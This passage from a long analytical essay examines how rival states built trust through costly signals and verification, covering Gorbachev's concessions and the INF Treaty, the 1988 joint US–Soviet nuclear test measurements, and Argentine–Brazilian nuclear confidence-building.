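The engineering did carry over. Soviet and American engineers designed a docking mechanism for Apollo–Soyuz in which either craft could take the active part, and Russia used a later version of it when the Space Shuttle docked with Mir in 1995. The design outlasted détente, but it became useful again only after the rivalry had ended for other reasons.

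### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and his officials believed that Moscow had violated every arms agreement it had signed. Kydd regards the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 as Gorbachev's first important costly signal.

According to Brookings (2016), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, three years after it took effect, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had also dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on American missile defences, and had agreed to include the SS-23, which Soviet negotiators said fell below the treaty's range limit. The Carnegie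 Endowment (2007) stresses a further concession, that inspectors could enter sensitive missile facilities in both countries for the first time.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, a Soviet government that meant to exploit Western trust would have lost secrecy and a weapon well suited to frightening Western Europe. But it would have kept its long-range missiles, which could hit the same cities, and it would no longer have faced American Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, warned publicly in 1987 that removing the missiles would leave Western Europe more exposed to the larger Soviet armies. If he was right, such a government might have welcomed the treaty even though it required larger cuts from the Soviet side.

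Reagan was much warmer. In Red Square in May 1988, he said that his phrase about an evil empire belonged to another era. The Senate had approved the treaty days earlier by 93 votes to 5, but senators didn't need to trust Gorbachev to support it, because it required him to destroy more missiles than the United States and to admit inspectors. The public was more cautious. *Shift Found in American View of Soviets*, a Los Angeles Times article published three months after the signing, summarized a study which found that most Americans were sceptical of the Soviet Union and wanted the United States to stay militarily strong.

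In April 1988, Gorbachev agreed to withdraw from Afghanistan, and the last Soviet troops left in February 1989. Washington had feared in 1980 that Moscow might use the country to threaten the Persian Gulf, so a Soviet government that meant to exploit Western trust would have given up something by leaving. But any kind of government would have had good reason to leave a war that had killed some 14,000 of its soldiers without bringing victory. The Reagan administration welcomed the withdrawal but reserved the right to keep arming the Afghan resistance as long as Moscow armed the government in Kabul.

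In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. These cuts would reduce the advantage that had worried Scowcroft. An exploiter hoping to overrun or intimidate Western Europe would have needed those tanks, though the Soviet Union would still have more tanks than NATO after the cuts.

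Washington was slow to reply. President George Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a policy review that lasted months. Scowcroft, now his national security adviser, said in January that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. The administration had some reason to wait, because Gorbachev had so far only promised the cuts, which would take two years.

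Some Soviet offers had received even less response. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a National Security Archive document collection, includes Soviet proposals to cut conventional forces in Europe by 25% and to begin talks on eliminating chemical weapons. The Archive argues that infighting kept the Reagan administration from taking up many such initiatives, and sees missed chances to end the Cold War sooner.

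In 1989 communist governments lost power across Eastern Europe, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The Soviet army, which had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, did not intervene. A Soviet leadership that meant to exploit Western trust would have lost its allies, its forward bases and the territory between it and West Germany, with little hope of getting them back. Bush was careful not to gloat over the Wall. By the end of the year he was saying that the world would be better if Gorbachev's economic reforms succeeded, and he had made more than a dozen proposals for cooperation, including lifting trade restrictions.

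Invented numbers can illustrate how two observers who disagree about the Soviet economy might judge these four steps. Both start with trust of 20% and think a reciprocator would take every step. One believes that Gorbachev could afford to continue the rivalry, and the other that the economy is forcing him to make concessions. For each step, the exploiter percentage is the chance that an exploiter who had taken the earlier steps would also take that step.

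| Step | Strong exploiter would take it | Trust afterwards | Exploiter in economic trouble would take it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 50% | 33% | 80% | 24% |
| Leaving Afghanistan | 70% | 42% | 95% | 25% |
| Troop cuts | 30% | 70% | 70% | 32% |
| Restraint in Eastern Europe | 10% | 96% | 30% | 61% |

The first observer passes 50% after the troop cuts, and the second only after Moscow gives up control of Eastern Europe. Scowcroft resembles the second. He expressed his doubts when Moscow was already scrapping missiles and leaving Afghanistan, and the administration became markedly more cooperative only as Moscow let Eastern Europe go.

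### Was it weakness?

The Soviet economy was stagnating, the oil price had collapsed in 1986 and the army was consuming a large share of national output. Any leader might have wanted to retreat, whatever his aims. Gorbachev's concessions might therefore show only that Moscow could no longer afford to compete, and a leader who meant to exploit the other side's trust might resume the rivalry once the economy recovered.

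Soviet weakness explains much about the timing of the concessions and probably most of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. It explains less about Eastern Europe, because other Soviet officials faced the same economy and wanted different policies. In August 1991 the defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to seize power to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. It is hard to imagine them letting every allied government fall in 1989 without a fight. They are the nearest thing to evidence of what an exploiter would have done in Gorbachev's place.

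American power also shaped the later bargains. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington's view of a stable nuclear balance prevailed over Moscow's in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), although the treaty appeared to reconcile the two. If so, the period's largest arms bargain owed a good deal to Soviet willingness to accept American terms. A hard bargain that follows a series of concessions may therefore reflect the weaker side's need for an agreement as much as the stronger side's trust.

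To separate the explanations, Haas (2007) compared the dates on which the main American decision-makers revised their view of the Soviet threat with the dates of changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. The method works best when those changes happen at different times, but in 1989 the loss of Eastern Europe at once reassured Americans about Soviet aims and reduced what the Soviet Union could do to them. A fall in perceived threat that year could therefore reflect either greater trust or reduced Soviet power.

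### Was it the two leaders?

Reagan and Gorbachev met at four summits between 1985 and 1988, and many historians credit the INF Treaty to the trust that grew between them. Wheeler, who holds that real trust means accepting a risk of exploitation, has done the most to develop the idea that leaders can build it by meeting face to face. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine examine whether the treaty itself involved accepting such a risk. Inspection does not remove the need for trust, because letting foreign officers into a country's most sensitive missile facilities creates a risk of its own.

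This explanation fits some facts better than Kydd's model does. Reagan and Gorbachev argued bitterly over missile defence at Reykjavik in 1986 but kept negotiating. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, deliberately cultivated such working relationships. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that Shultz treated arms control as a continuous exercise in confidence-building that must not stop because of Afghanistan. These contacts could also affect how American leaders interpreted a concession, since Yarhi-Milo found that leaders gave great weight to their own impressions of a counterpart.

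The change of American president in January 1989 is a partial test of whether the trust was personal. Gorbachev was still in office and his concessions still stood, but the new administration paused to judge them for itself, even though Bush knew Gorbachev a little from his time as vice-president. Reagan's confidence evidently didn't pass to Bush's advisers, as one would expect if much of it was personal. The INF Treaty survived the change because it was already law and inspectors were at work. Bush and Gorbachev later built a good relationship, but only as the larger Soviet concessions accumulated, so the chemistry between leaders can't be the whole explanation.

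### Did reform at home come first?

McManus and her coauthors think that Soviet domestic policy began building American trust before any missile was scrapped. Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, and Shultz recalled that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Glasnost, a policy of openness, let Soviet citizens speak more freely, and perestroika, a programme of economic restructuring, legalized some private enterprise. Americans who saw the Cold War as a conflict between a free society and a closed one took these changes as a sign that Soviet aims abroad had changed too.

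The theory rests on how little the value of such reforms depends on the rival. In the authors' model, β is the share of a step's payoff that comes only from the government's own choice. Take the figures that they use for illustration. On that share a reciprocator gains 1 by reforming and loses 0.1 by not reforming. On the rest, it loses 0.9 if it reforms and the rival takes advantage, and gets nothing if it doesn't reform and the rival is hostile. Even a reciprocator that is certain of being exploited will reform if

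β − 0.9(1 − β) > −0.1β, which means β > 0.45.

Above that level a reform can be as large as the government likes, because no response from the rival would make it a mistake, so Kydd's advice that suspicious states should start small doesn't apply. The paper notes that Gorbachev's first moves were revolutionary by Soviet standards. He expected glasnost to reduce corruption and improve management, and those benefits had little to do with what Washington did. The value of arms cuts, however, depended heavily on whether the Americans also cut.

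There is good evidence that American officials noticed Gorbachev's reforms. Shultz discussed Soviet economic reform with him at length in April 1987, eight months before the INF signing. Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in 1988 that Gorbachev and his reforms had improved the climate for superpower relations. A senior CIA analyst said that nobody could dismiss the changes as mere talk after late 1988, by which time a party conference had approved elections at lower levels of government and Gorbachev had removed several conservatives from high posts.

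Diplomats who want closer relations are probably quick to see meaning in a dissident's release. Shultz wanted closer relations, and so did Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, whose memoirs supply much of this evidence. By January 1989 Scowcroft had seen the visas, glasnost and the party conference, and he still doubted Gorbachev's purpose. A leader can reform at home and still plan to exploit other states, wanting a stronger economy for a later contest. The paper allows for this by assuming only a moderate link between domestic and foreign aims. It also counts Soviet restraint towards Baltic separatists among the reassuring signs, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1990 Chicago Council Survey* notes that Soviet forces intervened in the Baltic republics in January 1991.

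Opinion data fit neither theory neatly. The survey organization NORC found that the share of Americans who disliked Russia fell from 45% in 1982 to 27.5% in 1986, before the INF Treaty and Sakharov's release. Part of the fall was probably the shock of the Afghan invasion wearing off. Americans may also have felt safer, since the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* credited Reagan's military spending with making the public feel more secure. Dislike also differs from distrust, as the sceptical answers of 1988 show. The 1990 survey ranked the Soviet Union fourth among countries in American favour, which is consistent with the steps of 1988 and 1989 having a large effect, whether by showing good intentions or by removing the threat.

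### Comparing 1975 with 1987

Soviet leaders, the Soviet economy and American military spending all changed between the Apollo–Soyuz flight and the INF Treaty. Gorbachev also wanted a different relationship with the West than Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in 1975, had wanted. Peace might have followed a joint space flight under Gorbachev, and another quarrel might have followed an arms treaty under Brezhnev. Brezhnev did sign two SALT agreements, in 1972 and 1979, which limited long-range weapons without ending the rivalry. Comparing the flight with the treaty therefore can't show that large steps work and small ones fail.

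Brezhnev's government took part in the Apollo–Soyuz flight and then backed the Cuban intervention in Angola, so a small cooperative step doesn't show that a government will hold back elsewhere. Kosygin likewise used the hotline, which was set up to prevent war, to threaten war. Small steps may still help rivals whose aims have already changed, and the late 1980s provide some examples. Alongside the INF Treaty, Washington and Moscow signed modest agreements on fishing rights, space exploration and cultural exchanges. These came after Gorbachev's reforms had begun, so they can't have started the thaw.

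Comparisons within Gorbachev's years hold more constant, because the leader and the economic trouble were the same. The Bush administration's doubts outlasted the INF Treaty and faded only during 1989, when the Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe, which an exploiter would most have wanted to keep. That supports Kydd's claim that observers respond to how much a step would hurt an exploiter. But this is only one sequence, and its largest step came last, so nobody can say whether Bush would have trusted Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe as readily without the inspectors, troop cuts and releases of dissidents that came first.

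## The joint American–Soviet nuclear test measurements of 1988

American officials had accused the Soviet Union for years of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. The charge depended on how well the rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves. In 1988, while Gorbachev was scrapping missiles and promising troop cuts, the two governments tried to settle the dispute. Each country set off a nuclear explosion, and scientists from the other country measured it. Because the scientists came to compare instruments, the case helps to separate developing tools from any change in beliefs about intentions.

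### A limit without ratification

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defence secretary then insisted on 150. Both men took sides in the argument that followed. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, and van der Vink for a university consortium, and both organizations helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

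The Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, although both countries said they were observing the limit. President Carter set it aside because he wanted a complete ban on tests. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields (explosive energies) of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, which would have made later measurements more accurate. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and doubts about measurement were the stated reason for not ratifying.

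### Why the same signal could mean different yields

Seismologists estimate a test's yield from the size of the waves that reach distant instruments. The American formula was

M = A + B log q + a site correction,

where M is the magnitude of the signal, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants taken from explosions of known yield in Nevada and the Sahara. Nevada has unusually hot rock deep beneath it, which absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada constants overstate its yield unless the site correction is right. The United States had seen this at home. In 1965 it exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300.

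After the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. A scientific panel accepted the need for a site correction in 1977, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so halving the correction reduces the overestimate only to its square root. The Alaskan explosion, overstated by a factor of 3.75, would still have read as 155 kilotons. At a site where the Nevada formula doubled every yield, a legal test of 150 kilotons would have read as 212.

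The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, presented the correction in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* as the Carter administration's way of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow. The Alaskan explosion had shown the problem 12 years earlier, though the timing of the correction may look suspicious. Evernden and Marsh (1987) drew the opposite conclusion from the same geology in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, arguing that ignoring the differences between the sites had produced false claims of cheating.

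Even with the right correction, seismic estimates of a test's size vary. American officials described them as accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 of every 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses were right when they told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and a government planning to cheat couldn't know which way the error would fall.

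The next table shows the benefit of greater accuracy. It assumes that the site correction is right and that an observer sets the alarm threshold so that a legal 150-kiloton test would exceed it one time in 40.

| Error factor | Reading that raises the alarm | Chance that a 200-kiloton test raises it | Chance that a 300-kiloton test raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 | 28% | 92% |
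| 1.3 | 195 | 58% | over 99% |

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter complied once the chance of detection passed one third. With an error factor of two, the chance of detecting a single 200-kiloton test is well below that, although five such tests would have about an even chance of raising at least one alarm. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two on similar reasoning. They expected to notice a sustained programme of large tests and thought one or two undetected tests would bring little military advantage.

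Seismologists knew how to make yield estimates more accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress that van der Vink directed, explains that combining yield estimates from three independent kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, cuts the random error to a factor of 1.5. Combining estimates does not fix a wrong site correction, because that error shifts them all in the same direction. To remove it, the observer needs to calibrate the site by measuring an explosion there whose yield is known. The study estimated that calibration would reduce the error at the Soviet site to a factor of about 1.3.

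### A pause in testing and a private agreement

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Even with this pause, the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions between 1984 and 1987, against 62 by the United States. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the moratorium was a weaker signal of good faith than it appears, because a government planning to go on building weapons would have lost little by it.

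The Natural Resources Defense Council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site and matching stations in the United States. American university scientists set up the first on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a leading Soviet scientist as saying that the project was meant to convince sceptics that monitoring devices inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban. Because of the moratorium, the stations at first had no nuclear tests to record. Under the agreement, the Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site to help calibrate the site. The instruments clearly recorded one blast of only ten tons from 255 kilometres away.

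Politics, rather than a lack of instruments, had blocked an earlier plan for an American seismic station in Russia. The United States proposed the station, at Obninsk, in 1979, and Moscow accepted a few months later. By then Washington had decided that it couldn't supply the equipment, because it had tightened controls on technology exports after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In their Russian history of the 1986 project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that private organizations can change the international climate and achieve what politicians cannot. The project did open the way for other scientists. Once it was clear that Moscow would admit foreign stations, van der Vink's consortium and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy in 1988 on a wider network. The project had much less effect on the White House, which in 1987 rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run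 stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

### The two explosions

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method American scientists had developed in the 1970s. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and analysts estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed the estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could shift an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons, and analysts needed experience of the local rock to know which milliseconds of data to use. For an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, one choice of data gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower choice gave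 60. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the method was not significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

Formal talks on testing began in Geneva in November 1987. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the weapons laboratories had met there that year to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to use live nuclear explosions to compare methods of measuring them. They signed an agreement to do so at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Each country would explode a device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site, and both countries would measure each explosion on site, using CORRTEX or a similar method, and from a distance, using seismic stations.

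JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), an American government collection of translated news reports, shows how much access the joint measurements required. American technicians worked at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan from April, and a Soviet transport aircraft carried measuring equipment to the United States in June. That month the two governments also exchanged data on ten past explosions, five each, without waiting for ratification. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August. The Semipalatinsk explosion followed on 14 September, with the device 642 metres underground and 46 American specialists at the site. The American share cost about $25 million.

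The Nevada results embarrassed the United States. CORRTEX reportedly put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the test had complied. It was probably right, since an error factor of 1.3 makes a reading of 155 consistent with any yield from about 119 to 202. But Washington had treated similar readings from Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

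Priestley, Walter and colleagues estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres of the site (*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, 1990). Priestley and Walter had worked on the 1986 project. Washington refused to publish the two governments' own figures for the explosion even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had agreed.

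The cable and seismic methods could make up for each other's weaknesses. Many experts had doubted the value of Soviet calibration data because nobody could check the yields Moscow announced. An American cable at Semipalatinsk independently measured the yield of one explosion, so distant seismic stations could be calibrated against it. This comparison was simpler than an exchange of methods for testing AI systems would be, because both sides wanted to know a single physical quantity.

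### What the data settled

Scientists had largely answered the question of Soviet compliance before either explosion. In February 1987 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told the Senate that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that roughly as many American tests did too. Some estimates above the limit are expected when a country tests right up to it.

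Later evidence supported the same conclusion. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Scientists could compare four of them with estimates from crustal waves recorded in Norway, and the figures agreed within a factor of 1.3. The Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes recalculated the yields of Soviet tests with an average error factor of 1.14. The largest he found at Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site that had drawn most of the accusations, was 193 kilotons in July 1973, before there was a limit.

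American officials were slower to change their position. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency testified that the evidence strengthened the finding of likely violations. In February 1990 the Bush administration said only that past evidence had suggested some tests exceeded the limit. Because the new wording came after both the explosions and the fall of the Berlin Wall, its timing can't establish whether the explosions or the fall of the Wall mattered more.

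The 1990 protocol provided for both seismic monitoring and in-hole measurement of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion, Igor Palenykh, the chief Soviet negotiator, had called for combining the two methods. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it took effect on 11 December. The Center credits the joint experiment with bringing about ratification.

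### The charge of delay

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over measurement served to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb before it explodes, so it can't detect secret tests, the only kind left to detect under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued the method because time spent on it made demands for a ban easier to resist. His account is strong evidence because he opposed a ban himself.

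The administration openly opposed a ban. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House declared that the United States must go on testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library 1988). The rejected stations and unpublished data give critics good grounds to say that officials exaggerated the uncertainty. It is less clear that the joint experiment delayed a ban. Van der Vink and Paine themselves name American unwillingness to stop testing as the main obstacle, and better seismology would not have removed it.

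Moscow had its own reasons to take part. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that after the moratorium failed to win an American response, Soviet negotiators wanted to avoid offending Washington so that they could get agreements on long-range missiles and conventional forces. The two governments cooperated on measurement even though they wanted opposite things from it. TASS complained after the Nevada test that the Soviet side saw the experiment as a step towards ending tests, while the Americans saw it as a way to monitor tests that would continue.

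### Measurement and the thaw

The political thaw deserves much of the credit for ratification. The failure of the Obninsk station shows that bad relations could stop cooperation on measurement even after both governments had agreed to it. The two governments announced the talks on testing in September 1987, within days of their agreement in principle on the INF Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. The testing treaty had also become easier to accept. Before its limit took effect, both countries had hurried to test larger warheads for their next generation of missiles, and greater missile accuracy later made very large yields less important. By 1990, ratification required them to give up almost nothing more.

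But the thaw alone could not settle where inspectors would drill or which readings were reliable. Senators had said they couldn't be sure how large Soviet tests were, and the protocol addressed this concern with methods that both countries had already used on each other's territory. Although the Soviet Union might have accepted American cables at its test site without a trial, Palenykh said the two explosions would supply material that the negotiators had lacked for drafting the protocol. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the usefulness of a method his side liked less.

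There is little sign that the experiment changed anyone's judgement of Soviet intentions. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, told reporters at Semipalatinsk that the work was creating a new level of trust between people and between states, but he knew the Soviet scientists and was speaking at a celebration. A government that meant to exploit American trust could easily have set off one legal, pre-announced explosion in front of guests, so the test showed almost nothing about Soviet aims.

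The scientists' stations outlasted the Soviet government they were built to monitor. By 1993, the network agreed on in 1988 had 11 stations working in Russia, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

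## Argentina and Brazil: from nuclear rivals to mutual inspection, 1979–1994

In the late 1970s, Argentina and Brazil had military governments whose armed forces kept plans for war against each other. Both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and both worked secretly on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Over the following years, the two governments signed a cooperation agreement and issued joint declarations, and their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants. Since the early 1990s, the two countries have inspected each other's nuclear plants. More than any other case, this one looks like a series of small steps that ended in a hard security bargain.

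In March 2012, seven former officials from the two countries discussed these events with historians in Rio de Janeiro, with declassified documents in front of them. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). They warn that the officials had a motive to make the process sound smoother than it was, because both countries use its success to resist more intrusive international inspection. The archives show more friction than the officials tended to remember.

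### The river dispute came first

From 1967 to 1979 the two countries quarrelled over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay planned and built on the Paraná River a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Argentina wanted its own dam downstream, but if the reservoir there rose too high, it would flood Itaipu's turbine chambers. Brazil expected Itaipu to supply about 30% of its energy. Some Argentines feared that Brazil would open the floodgates and flood the plains below. Oscar Camilión, then Argentina's ambassador to Brazil, recalled a Brazilian colleague describing the talks as Brazil's most difficult of the century.

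Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat who worked on energy at the time, said that the economic side of his ministry wanted to start with the easier issue, nuclear cooperation with Argentina, to make the dam dispute matter less. The political side wanted to settle the dam dispute first, and President Ernesto Geisel agreed. Argentina and Brazil drafted nuclear agreements four times between 1967 and 1979 but signed none of them. In October 1979 they settled the dam dispute with Paraguay, and seven months later they signed their first nuclear agreement. The two countries therefore resolved their hardest quarrel before they began nuclear cooperation, the reverse of what easy-first diplomacy recommends.

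The settlement was large enough to count as a useful first step in Kydd's model, but it revealed little about nuclear aims, because a government that wanted a bomb could have agreed on water levels without limiting its nuclear program. Argentina also had a pressing reason to settle, whatever it thought of Brazil, because it faced a possible war with Chile in late 1978. Camilión and his colleagues remembered the agreement mainly as removing an obstacle. João Figueiredo, the general who became Brazil's president in March 1979, also helped bring about the settlement. He had lived in Argentina as a boy during his father's exile and had promised to end the dispute within a year.

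### What each nuclear step gave away

The 1980 agreement covered industrial projects. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, and a Brazilian company made the base of the pressure vessel for an Argentine reactor. Two other projects failed. Argentina's method of purifying uranium didn't suit Brazilian ore, and the Brazilian company that ran the power plant refused to test Argentine fuel tubes because nobody had consulted it. Neither government showed the other its enrichment work, and both continued it in secret after signing. A government that meant to exploit the other could have done the same, so the agreement was no evidence of good faith.

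The cooperation was also meant to reduce American pressure on both countries. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, said that the commission's head, Carlos Castro Madero, expected this pressure to grow. Castro Madero thought the two countries could relieve it only by cooperating to convince other governments that neither had a military programme.

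In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret even from Ornstein for most of its construction. Argentina's military president wrote privately to Figueiredo before the announcement, a gesture that Brazilian officials welcomed, according to Americas Quarterly (2015). Argentina gave up little by sending the letter, since Brazil learned the news only shortly before everyone else. The Brazilians calmed down because a diplomat at their embassy studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that the plant couldn't enrich uranium on a significant scale. Brazil still responded by putting more effort into its own enrichment programme.

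Over the next two years each side made a more ambitious offer. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, speaking unofficially, suggested that both countries renounce "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Some engineers then favoured these for digging canals, but they require the same kind of device as a weapon. Argentina agreed, but the diplomat's ministry could not win support at home and dropped the idea. In May 1985 Argentina's new civilian government proposed that the two countries inspect each other's plants, and Brazil put off answering.

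Refusals like these apparently didn't lower Argentine trust as sharply as the earlier arithmetic implies, because Argentine officials had another explanation for them. Adolfo Saracho, who headed nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said they knew Brazil's government was divided. Castro Neves confirmed this from the Brazilian side. Several Brazilian agencies were competing for control of nuclear policy, and some officials feared that mutual inspection would strengthen one agency at another's expense.

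Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil met at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985. They declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group, though Brazil again refused to commit itself to inspections. A government that intended to exploit the other's trust could have signed the same declaration. Alfonsín's more striking gesture was to ask Sarney, on arrival, to take him to the Itaipu dam. Saracho thought the visit created the confidence needed for later steps. The Brazilian military had not been relying on gestures, however, and about a month before the meeting its aircraft had twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

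The relationship was tested in August 1986, when *Folha de São Paulo* revealed two deep shafts at Cachimbo in northern Brazil and said that the air force had drilled them for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that they were for nuclear waste. Saracho recalled that relations were so good that Argentina asked for nothing more. Ornstein attributed Argentina's response to the lack of any sign that Brazil was close to a test. Both may be right, but Ornstein's reason would have been enough even for a government with no special trust in Brazil. Their memories also conflict with the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists, which participants in a 1996 workshop did not challenge.

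### The presidential visits

In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney and Brazilian technicians around Pilcaniyeu. Two months later Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, after Sarney had sent an adviser, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín in person. Alfonsín congratulated Brazil and said he shared its pride, according to the Brazilian embassy's cable home, *Brazil-Argentine relations. Nuclear cooperation. Mission of Ambassador Rubens Ricupero* (1987). In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Iperó. The Wilson Center reports that the two presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee that met every 120 days. In November they visited an Argentine plant at Ezeiza for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

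The host of such a visit gives up some secrecy, since visiting engineers can see what kind of machines a plant has and roughly how many, which is awkward for a government that wants to hide how close it is to a bomb. But visitors see only what the host chooses to show them that day, and they don't learn where the uranium goes afterwards. A tour can also be faked. Before 1983, when the American embassy sent its nuclear attaché to look at Pilcaniyeu, the Argentines camouflaged the site and gave him a false tour, from which he learned nothing. And when the presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, each government had already announced the plant it was showing.

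A rough calculation suggests how much the visits could signal. Suppose 90% of reciprocators would host such a visit, and so would 60% of exploiters. A neighbour that saw a 50% chance it was dealing with a reciprocator would raise that estimate to 60% after a visit, a real gain but far from decisive.

The visits may have been more informative than this because they were likely to lead to greater openness. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against returning Alfonsín's invitation because he feared that cooperation, once begun, would bring growing pressure for openness. He was right, and an official who wanted to keep a weapons option would have had the same objection. Going ahead would therefore have been somewhat risky for a leader with that aim, even though the tour itself showed little. Nazareth's advice isn't evidence that he wanted a bomb, since a nuclear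 agency has commercial secrets and its own independence to protect.

The two presidents were also addressing other countries. In Fleck's interview *Amizade de Sarney e Alfonsín freou corrida nuclear no Cone Sul*, Sarney recalled that his team called the visits "photo diplomacy" and said they showed that neither country had anything left to hide.

Brazil's own progress may have mattered more than the visits. Ricupero told the Rio meeting that before Brazil mastered enrichment, its nuclear establishment would hardly discuss restraint. Afterwards, he said, it was "as if we had tied the game", and a freeze would leave neither side behind. Fleck's *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, however, quotes Sarney as saying in a second interview that the Pilcaniyeu visit revealed an Argentine lead of ten years. That is hard to reconcile with Brazil's enrichment announcement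 two months later, and he may have remembered his surprise more accurately than the size of the gap.

### Counting the uranium

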